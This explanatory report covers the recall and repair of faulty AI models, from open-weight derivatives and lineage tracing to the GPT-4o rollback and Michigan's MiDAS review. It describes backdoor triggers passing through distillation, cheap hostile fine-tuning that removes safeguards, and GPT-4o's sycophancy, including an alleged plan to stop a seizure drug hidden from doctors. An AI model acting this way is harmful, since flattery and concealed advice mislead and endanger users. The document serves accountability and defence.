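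A public warning can reach people whom the developer doesn't know, including those who downloaded the model from a mirror. It should list the hashes of the affected files so that companies can search their own machines and hosting sites can search their collections. A hash search finds only exact copies. *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, a page by the software vendor PromptLayer, describes an archive that holds two versions of the model. One is identical to the original, but a search for the original hash would miss the other, which stores the numbers in a more compact format and has extra information at the start of the file. Models that somebody has trained further are even harder to recognise. A warning also won't reach everyone, and malicious users can learn from it which version to look for, a risk the developer has to weigh when deciding how soon to publish.

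A corrected version helps people who want the fault gone and are able to switch. The UK institute suggests that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. This can be slow. Nearly two years after its release, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face, although a Stability AI spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that later versions had strong safeguards and filtered training data. Some users may have built software around version 1.5, and others may have wanted its weaker filtering. A successor will probably displace a flawed model faster if it is also clearly better at the tasks people use the model for.

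The last measure is to protect the people or systems that misuse would harm, and it is the only one that doesn't depend on finding the copies. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which one company's powerful model leaks, and people use it to develop attacks that get past the safeguards on a second company's hosted model. The second company shuts down its model, obtains the leaked one, and uses it to train better detection before restoring service.

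Protection against abuse images depends on finding the images and identifying the children in them. Thorn is working to make detection more reliable, and an essay in IEEE Spectrum calls for search engines to block results for "undressing" services and for payment companies to stop serving them. These measures affect anyone who relies on a cooperating company, whichever copy of the model they use. They miss private exchanges, and hash lists of known images cannot match an image that a model has just created. Investigators also find it increasingly hard to tell generated images from photographs of a child in danger. In Thorn's samples, the share of AI-generated abuse images that looked like photographs rose from about 66% to 82.8%.

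### Safeguards that have to work before release

Because these measures depend so heavily on other people, researchers have looked for safeguards that a developer can build into the weights. The main threat to such safeguards is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. People fine-tune open models for many ordinary purposes, but some do it to restore harmful abilities. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

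One approach is to filter the training data. If a developer removes texts about a subject such as biological weapons before training, the model may never learn enough about it to be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute tested this with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group. They found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it discarded many harmless documents.

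Filtering has several limits. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model that can search the web might find such a text itself, although Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a model without the relevant knowledge would do this compared with one that has it. Filtering was ineffective when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. In studies so far, it seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. It is also unclear how a developer could filter out knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping knowledge of how to defend them.

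A developer may learn that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. If the old weights are already public, they stay in circulation even after the new model is released.

Defences added after training are easier to revise but weaker. Their designers often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other teams have tested them, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps, and the more resistant ones tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Filtered models can resist thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack with that many steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that collecting suitable data would be much of an obstacle.

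Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, which involves fine-tuning a private copy towards a harmful ability and measuring how dangerous it becomes. The test doesn't strengthen the model, but if the result is alarming, the developer can still withhold the weights. The UK AI Security Institute considers such audits, together with filtered training data, the most important techniques for open models.

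Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten widely downloaded families of open models released in 2025. Six families' documents mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how the model behaved after hostile modification. None of the documents mentioned training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The developers may have done more than they reported, and Casper and colleagues did not assess the quality of the work.

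The tests are immature. There is no standard procedure, results vary with the training data and settings that the testers choose, and most research covers fine-tuning but not other ways of altering a model. Test results can also become outdated. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers can find new ways to get more out of an existing model, for instance by connecting it to outside tools. A hosted provider can respond with new limits, but a publisher of weights has to hope that the original safety margin was wide enough.

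Developers can also postpone the step they can't reverse, as Gray advised for actions such as paying out cash. In a staged release, a developer first offers the model from its own servers or to a small group, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only later, so rollback still works until then. This method catches faults that show up quickly. Researchers reported the misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5 about eight months after its release and the abuse images in its training data after about fourteen months, so a trial of a few weeks might have missed both.

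European policy also focuses mainly on steps taken before publication. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to put safeguards in place before release, document the model clearly, and inform the people who will build on it about risks.

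### What openness contributes to recovery

Openness made LAION-5B hard to recall, but it also allowed Thiel to find the problem. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can check what is in them. Outsiders can learn much less about the data behind closed systems. They know that Google used LAION data for the first version of its image generator Imagen because Google confirmed it, as PetaPixel notes. Publishing weights alone doesn't solve this, because many developers of open-weight models keep their training data private.

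Thiel drew a different lesson, arguing in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that a dataset scraped from the entire web should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made it at all, and that nobody should have released it openly without far more rigorous checks. The two positions are partly compatible. LAION now requires people to state their affiliation before downloading the new dataset, so researchers can inspect it and there is some record of who has a copy.

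Outsiders can also repair an open model without waiting for its developer. Hugging Face encouraged users to choose Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant that detects and suppresses inappropriate images. The release of DeepSeek R1's weights let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. If a developer has gone out of business or lost interest, as Runway had with its old models, outsiders may be the only people left to repair them. Users don't have to adopt an outsider's version, just as they don't have to adopt an official one.

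A careful user can benefit from the fact that nobody can withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a hosted model may break the products that customers have built on it, and that in some industries this could cost lives. A hospital with its own copy of an open model could keep using it for unaffected tasks while testing a replacement. Investigators can also keep the exact faulty version and reproduce the failure whenever they need to. With a hosted model, they depend on the provider to preserve the old version and give them access.

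A developer may also be unable to recall weights it keeps on a server. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker could steal or reconstruct a hosted model, and the developer would have no more control over that copy than over a published one. A stolen model may reach fewer people, at least until the thief shares it, but the honest outsiders who might study and repair an open model would not have it. Companies with hosted models therefore have reason to prepare for losing control of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers, regulators and cloud companies agree in advance on a plan that sets out who holds what information, who can shut down what, and when each must tell the others.

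## How do flaws reach modified copies of a model, and can the copies be traced?

After Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, thousands of other models there still named it as their parent. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, counted 3,038 references to the missing page. Such derivatives can keep a parent's flaw, lose it or acquire a new one, depending partly on how they were made.

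### Further training

*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a fine-tuned model keeps from its parent: knowledge, the way it splits text into units, associations and default opinions, licence terms, and anything hidden in the weights. Hidden content can include memorised training data or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Fine-tuning, as commonly practised, changes a small part of the information in the weights and mostly teaches the model a format for its answers, so a fault from the original training will probably persist unless the new examples relate to it.

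*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four fine-tuned models on 4,442 groups of opinion questions, asking each question 30 times directly and 30 times within different scenarios. A model counted as biased on a question if it kept giving the same answer although others were reasonable. Depending on the model, 35.8% to 77.7% of the direct questions showed a bias, but only about a quarter of these biases persisted across the scenarios. The persistent biases were much more likely to match the answer the model favoured before fine-tuning, and they were harder to remove with corrective training. The match suggests that the fine-tuned models inherited these biases but doesn't prove it, since the fine-tuning examples may have favoured the same answers.

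Fine-tuning can also remove protection that the parent had. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) documents a loss of safety in fine-tuned versions of small open models with one to two billion weights each. The researchers chose 14 models for variety, including some whose makers had trained them on harmful data or deliberately removed their refusals. The sample therefore can't show how common the loss is.

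### Small add-on weights

Many people don't retrain the whole model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves each of the parent's tables of weights, W₀, as it is and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training fills in the two narrow tables B and A. The rank r sets how narrow they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 add-on has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

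An add-on leaves all of the parent's faulty weights in use, so it can at most counteract the fault. A user may be able to repair the copy easily by loading the same add-on onto a corrected parent. Somebody would have to test the new combination, though, because the add-on's maker trained it to fit the old weights.

### Compression

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The rounded weights stay close to the originals, so most flaws probably survive, but rounding can also create new ones. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes to which a model may answer "unknown". With 3 bits per weight, the models gave biased answers to 6–21% of the questions they had answered without bias at full precision, and they chose "unknown" 17.4% less often.

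Perplexity, a common quality check that measures how badly a model predicts text, gave little warning of this. It rose by less than 0.5% at 8 digits and, in the most resilient model, by less than 11% at 3 digits. However, according to earlier research that *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews, compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse requests, and moderate compression to 4 digits sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness.

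### Merging

Developers merge models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base versions, which lacked that training, in varying proportions. Safety scores on a test of toxic language worsened as the base's share grew, then levelled off near the base's own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen's staying between 60% and 62%, so the merge had weakened the effect of the safety training without removing the knowledge.

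The study argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That is a reasonable point about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't help someone who picks the merged model believing it is as safe as the safer of its parents. The claim may also be too strong. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did, and that careless merging can pass on or amplify a parent's weaknesses. Testing the parents therefore can't establish that the merged model is safe.

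### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn mistakes that appear in those outputs. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that it can also pick up traits that the outputs don't seem to contain, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026.

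Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main subliminal learning experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They removed badly formatted answers, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student began as a copy of the same model as the teacher and never saw the instruction. They trained a control student on sequences from a teacher without the instruction. For several animals, the first student named the teacher's favourite more often than the control did.

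The effect was larger for politicians. One control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher named him in about 78%. The number sequences may reveal little about a teacher's preference. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the sequences of a panda-favouring teacher from ordinary ones (it scored 0.53, where chance is 0.50), so somebody checking the training data would probably have found nothing wrong.

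The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Alibaba's Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Sequences of chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. For some animals, such as elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen students named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they retrained all the weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it doesn't require LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that it depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. With the prompt used in training, one Qwen student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time. With an empty prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original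 model's 8.9%.

Studies also disagree on whether teacher and student must come from the same base model, as Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and in a stronger setup by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%). But *Tracing Subliminal Learning* reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. It used models without chat training, which may account for some of the difference. Investigators have reason to test students from the teacher's family first, but they can't rule out students from other families.

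Backdoors seem to pass less easily through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teacher models refused requests almost every time the trigger appeared, but student models trained on their text inherited little of this behavior. Students inherited substantially more when they were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word.

Even a student model that shows its teacher's flaw may have learned it from another source. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studies a teacher that refuses any request ending in the rare string "tq". The researchers tested teachers and students on 120 instructions with the exact trigger, with six other strings of the same length, and with no trigger. The other strings were included to check whether a student would refuse after any odd ending. Because the training prompts also contained the trigger, the researchers trained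 reference students to separate the teacher's influence from that of the data. With Llama and Gemma models, the reference students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones, so using a teacher without the backdoor might not have prevented it. Qwen students, however, needed the teacher to learn the backdoor.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

An investigator tracing a faulty model's derivatives would first look at what their makers have declared. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 direct links between a parent and a fine-tuned child. Some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. One modest family began with an IBM Granite model that had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had children of their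 own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

These trees include only the relationships that uploaders recorded. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on the site and found that uploaders named a base model for 29.6% and training datasets for 7.1%. Some of the models with no base model listed are originals, so the share of derivatives without a stated parent is unknown. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of people who publish and use models, the two most serious barriers to tracing are undocumented base models and records scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers.

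Records also get worse as models are copied and modified. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's descriptive page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have pages labelled as automatically generated. The stated licence changed in about 15% of recorded parent-child links, often to a more permissive one, even where this may have broken the parent's terms. A user who reads only the child's page may never learn of a restriction or warning on the parent's. Deletions leave further gaps. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others named as a source were missing.

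### Inferring parentage

The weights themselves contain evidence of descent. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a child model remains numerically close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues used this similarity to fill in missing parent-child links. Their method subtracts one model's weights from another's, squares the differences and adds them up. A small total suggests a close relationship but doesn't show which model came first, so the method also uses upload dates. In 99.73% of recorded pairs, the parent was uploaded first.

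The method found the correct links for 78.87% of the models tested in the Qwen2.5-0.5B family, 80.44% in the Llama-3.2-1B family and 85.10% in the Stable Diffusion 2 family. The best earlier method tested did so for between 19% and 51%. Much of the gain came from rules about how people use the site. One rule assumes that no other models are derived from compressed copies, which was true of 99.41% of the compressed copies on record. Without that rule, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 36.59%.

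An error rate of 15–21% is tolerable when listing models to test, but not when deciding which are safe. The method needs access to the weights, and it doesn't cover distillation, where the student may share none of the teacher's weights. For merged models, it relies largely on the parent models the uploader has named.

If a model is available only through a product, an investigator can compare its outputs with those of its suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends both models the same prompts and counts how often their answers agree. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test checks whether the match is significantly closer than with a set of control models. If it isn't, the result is inconclusive. Developers can also put a watermark into the weights before release, such as an unusual behaviour that identifies the model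 later, but Casper and colleagues note that durable, unobtrusive watermarks are difficult to make.

### A tracing example

Suppose a developer publishes a base model that recommends twice the safe children's dose of a painkiller. A hobbyist compresses the model and uploads the smaller version. A clinic fine-tunes the hobbyist's copy on medical letters and uploads the result. A company then uses the clinic's model in an advice app for parents. When the developer discovers the error, it deletes the base model, releases a corrected one and publishes the hash of the faulty file.

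| Copy | Public record | Match with the published hash | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's compressed copy | May name the base, whose page is now gone | No, because compression rewrites the file | Its weights are very close to the base's |
| Clinic's fine-tune | May name the compressed copy, the base or nothing | No | Its weights and outputs probably still resemble the base's |
| Company's app | Probably none | No | Outsiders can test its answers, and the company can check which file it installed |

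Once someone identifies the clinic's model, the developer can add that file's hash to the warning. The app company will then get a match if it stored the file unchanged. Investigators may have to repeat this for each generation of modified copies.

The search is harder if the clinic published only a LoRA add-on. That file contains none of the base model's weights, so investigators cannot compare it directly with the base and depend on the clinic to say which model it belongs to.

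The rule about compressed copies can also mislead investigators. Horwitz and colleagues' method would treat the hobbyist's copy as having no descendants and might attach the clinic's model directly to the base model. This does no harm if the wrong dose came from the base model, because the clinic's model still appears among its descendants. If compression caused the error, investigators would find no descendants of the hobbyist's copy and miss both the clinic and the app.

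### The Log4j precedent

Ordinary software has had a similar problem. Log4j is a free component that records what a Java program does, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. A feature added in 2013 let attackers take control of a computer by getting a specially written message into its log. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the volunteers who maintain Log4j learned of the flaw on 24 November 2021 and released an upgrade on 10 December, the day after the flaw became public.

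The upgrade didn't repair the products that contained Log4j. Nobody had a "customer list", and the component was often several layers deep in other software, where common scanning tools could miss it. Many organisations had to wait for their suppliers to investigate and update each product. Some governments and companies already asked for software bills of materials, which list a product's components, but none of the groups the board spoke to had used one to find Log4j. The US cybersecurity agency CISA compiled a public list of affected products with help from researchers and suppliers. Meanwhile, people found more flaws, and the maintainers released three further upgrades by 28 December.

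One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response. In July 2022 the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "a decade or longer". It knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure, and attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, although few organisations collected data on exploitation.

Log4j was a separate part, which made it easier to repair than a model derivative in one important respect. A supplier could replace it and keep the rest of the product, and an organisation that couldn't upgrade at once could delete the one file with the vulnerable code. A fully fine-tuned model has no such part, because the new training has altered the same weights that carry the fault.

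### Rebuilding and testing derivatives

Correcting the base model in the dosing example therefore fixes none of the three later products. The hobbyist has to compress the new version, the clinic has to repeat its fine-tuning, and the company has to install the result. The clinic could skip the hobbyist and start from the corrected base, but it would still need its original training data and settings. If a maker has lost interest, outsiders can rarely do this work instead, because few makers name their training data.

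Some derivatives may not need a full rebuild. The clinic could train its model further on correct doses, or the company could block dosing questions in the app. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that requires no further training and restores some of the safety lost in fine-tuning. All of these are forward fixes that somebody has to apply and check on each derivative.

Before asking for any of this, an investigator should test whether the derivative has the fault. The clinic's model may have learned the right dose from the clinic's letters, in which case nothing needs rebuilding urgently. The test should include many wordings of the dosing question, because some biases disappear when the scenario changes. It should also use the app's own system prompt and the company's chosen compression level. If a backdoor is suspected, the investigator should test strings similar to the trigger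 as well as the trigger itself, as *Inherited or Learned?* does.

Nobody can test every descendant of a popular model, and the parent's popularity is a poor guide to which versions people use. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the parent's. A heavily used compressed copy may be worth testing before the original.

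## What remains to be repaired after a hosted model is reverted?

A provider that runs the only copy of a model does not have to track down other copies when it reverts the model. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. The rollback did not correct the answers people had already received.

### The GPT-4o rollback

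OpenAI described the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model's sycophancy included complimenting users, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The fault arose in the process OpenAI uses to refine its models, in which a set of reward signals scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

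Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company also says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, three of whom said the team opened a chat channel to discuss the problem.

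The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and also had flaws. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. It was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. Of the four conditions for a successful rollback, OpenAI fully met the one about control but only partly met the one about having a good earlier state to return to.

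OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an early trial phase for volunteers, and an announcement of known limitations with each update. In a note on OpenAI's fuller account (2025), the software developer Simon Willison compared it to a good outage postmortem. The account also shares such a postmortem's omissions. OpenAI examined its own training, testing and communication. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI did not mention in either account reviewing the answers the faulty version had given or contacting any of the people who had received them.

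### Documented effects and allegations

The best experimental evidence on how sycophantic answers affect people comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm what users had done and another not to. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A second experiment, in which 804 people read invented conflicts and ready-made answers, found larger effects in the same direction.

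The participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and thought its answers were better. A provider may therefore struggle to find harmed users through their complaints, since the people most affected may be the most satisfied. However, the researchers used their own chatbot and recorded beliefs and intentions, not later behaviour. Their results make it likely that the April update strengthened some users' mistaken beliefs, but they don't show how many users were affected or for how long.

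Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't tie these cases to the April update alone, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove the chatbot caused it.

Other accounts are still allegations. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another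 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, eight US states had sued earlier that month, citing harms that include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Even if they win, the judgments may not show how much harm the five days in April caused.

### How outputs persist

What a provider can still repair depends on where its model's output ended up.

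Reverting a model doesn't stop people from acting on advice it already gave. The provider may have a record of the conversation but usually can't see whether the user followed the advice. If the user is partway through a plan, such as a gradual change of medication, a correction can prevent further harm. A mistaken belief from the model is harder to correct, because the user may no longer remember where it came from.

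A decision about a person, such as a refused loan or a finding of fraud, remains officially in force after the model is reverted. The organisation that made it normally has a record of it and the power to reverse it. But the person may not know that a computer was involved, and so may have no reason to ask for a review.

Code that the model wrote stays in every product that includes it. A team that has merged faulty code can test it, find the date of the change in its version history, and fix or remove it. Customers who have installed the product then need an update, as they did with Log4j. The version history may not show whether a model wrote a given line, or which model did.

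Published text and images spread through other people's copies. A publisher can correct its own page and add a notice, but readers may have quoted the error elsewhere, and most will never return to the page.

A fault can return after a rollback through records that later systems read. ChatGPT, for example, can remember details about a user between conversations, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that this memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If the faulty version stored a note that a user's weak business plan was brilliant, the restored version could read the note and build on it. The thumbs-up ratings users gave to flattering answers in April could also teach the next model to flatter, unless OpenAI leaves them out of its training data. OpenAI's two accounts don't establish whether either happened.

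An output can also move from one form to another. A model's mistaken summary of a medical appointment may enter a patient's file, where an insurer's software reads it and refuses a claim. Reversing the refusal would leave the summary in the file, ready to cause the next one. (Agents can also cause lasting effects by acting directly, without a person in between.)

### A look-back review

Before anyone can repair outputs that persist, someone has to find them. A look-back review does this in six steps. The GPT-4o update can illustrate them, although OpenAI has not described carrying out such a review.

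1. Define the faulty period. Dates alone are not precise enough, because during the rollout and the rollback two people using ChatGPT at the same moment could get different versions. A few users had also tried the update before its launch. The reviewers therefore need to know which version produced each answer. If they count the March version as faulty too, the period starts a month earlier and continues after the rollback.

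2. Retrieve the outputs, together with the users' questions and the system prompt in force at the time. For GPT-4o the prompt matters because OpenAI changed it on the Sunday night, before it replaced the model. If another company has built a product on the model, that company may hold the only record of what its customers saw.

3. Test a sample. Reviewers pick answers at random and judge how many show the fault. They can also put the old questions to a sound version and compare, much as Brown and Patterson's mail server compared a replay with what users had already seen. A language model can word the same advice in many ways, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

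4. Rank the faulty outputs by severity. The ranking should take account of how bad the likely harm is, how many people it affects and whether a correction could still prevent it. A user who may be stopping a medicine comes before one who received too much praise for a poem.

5. Contact the people affected. A useful message identifies the answer, explains what was wrong with it and suggests what to do now. For decisions, the people to contact include those the decision was about, who may never have used the model.

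6. Correct or compensate. This can mean reversing a decision, amending a record, telling anyone who received a copy, or paying for a loss. The reviewers should then check that later systems are reading the corrected record.

Random samples can miss rare but serious faults. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find none that is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If 500 million users had each received one answer, up to about 500,000 of those answers could be dangerous. Reviewers therefore also need to search directly for answers on risky subjects such as medication.

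A sample can also show how common a problem is without identifying the people who have it. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that this would be 560,000 people. The company has since begun to search conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, but it was not looking for any signs of distress when it rolled GPT-4o back in spring 2025.

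### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

A large look-back took place in Michigan, over a system much simpler than a language model. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, MiDAS used logic trees, or branching sets of rules, to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. If a claimant didn't return a questionnaire, or chose certain answers on it, the system found fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to protest.

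Many claimants did not know they had anything to protest. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Teddy Broe, who collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled that he had been ineligible and demanded more than $8,000, including penalties and interest. It sent its messages to his online account, which he had stopped using when his benefits ended. In May 2015 the agency took his tax refunds. It first rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered, decided in his favour that November and returned the money.

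The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, but the earlier findings still stood. The four claimants in the *Cahoo* case lost money months or years after the system's fraud findings against them, when the state seized their tax refunds, took part of their wages or refused them new benefits. An early review could have cancelled such findings before the state collected on them.

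The agency first reviewed cases that the computer had decided alone. By December 2016 it had finished 22,427 of them and overturned 93%, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). In January 2017 the agency announced that it was also reviewing cases in which its staff had taken part.

The final figures appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The agency had re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in cases that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The investigators seem to have caught some of the computer's mistakes,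 but they also missed many.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the agency had misread wage data. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the agency averaged it, so someone who had earned it all before losing a job could appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. Interim figures from May 2017 link 72% of reversals in staff-assisted cases to this averaging. Reviewers had to reopen each case to find out whether to cancel the whole debt or only the penalty.

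By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but the refunds did not make up for what people had lost while they were without the money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies, and says that some claimants still fail credit checks. The agency could void its own findings, but by then other organisations had recorded the bankruptcies those findings had led to.

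Compensation for these further losses took much longer. Claimants sued in September 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages. The parties then settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) said claimants would be paid by the end of March.

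Even then, many eligible people received nothing from the settlement. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people (39%) filed claims. Some of the others may have moved, missed the notice or decided the claim wasn't worth the trouble. An organisation that already knows whom it harmed and by how much can pay them without waiting for an application.

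Michigan had advantages over a chatbot's provider because each case had a named person, a recorded decision and usually a sum of money. The provider may have only an account and a conversation, and no way to tell from either what the user did next.

### Privacy and repair

Michigan could also repair so much because it had kept its records. During settlement negotiations, a mediator used detailed records to work out how many people the system had affected, how much money the state had seized and how much it had already returned, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). If the agency had deleted the records, claimants would have had to prove their losses one by one.

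Keeping records is more troubling when they are private conversations. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of a real person for "serious conversations". Logs of such conversations can leak, and a company that keeps them for safety may later find other uses for them. The states suing OpenAI also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The look-back also invades privacy, because a person or a program has to go through the conversations. A warning about medical advice could reveal an illness to anyone who shares the user's email account. A provider that deletes its logs promptly avoids most of these dangers.

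But deleting logs also protects the provider, whose interests may differ from its users'. Once the logs are gone, nobody can ask the provider to find the people it harmed, and those people may have trouble proving what the model told them. Users can save their own copies, but few will before they know something is wrong.

Between keeping everything and keeping nothing, a provider has several options:

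| What the provider keeps | Can it measure the fault? | Can it find the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations, with account, version and time | Yes | Yes, and it can tell each person which answer was wrong |
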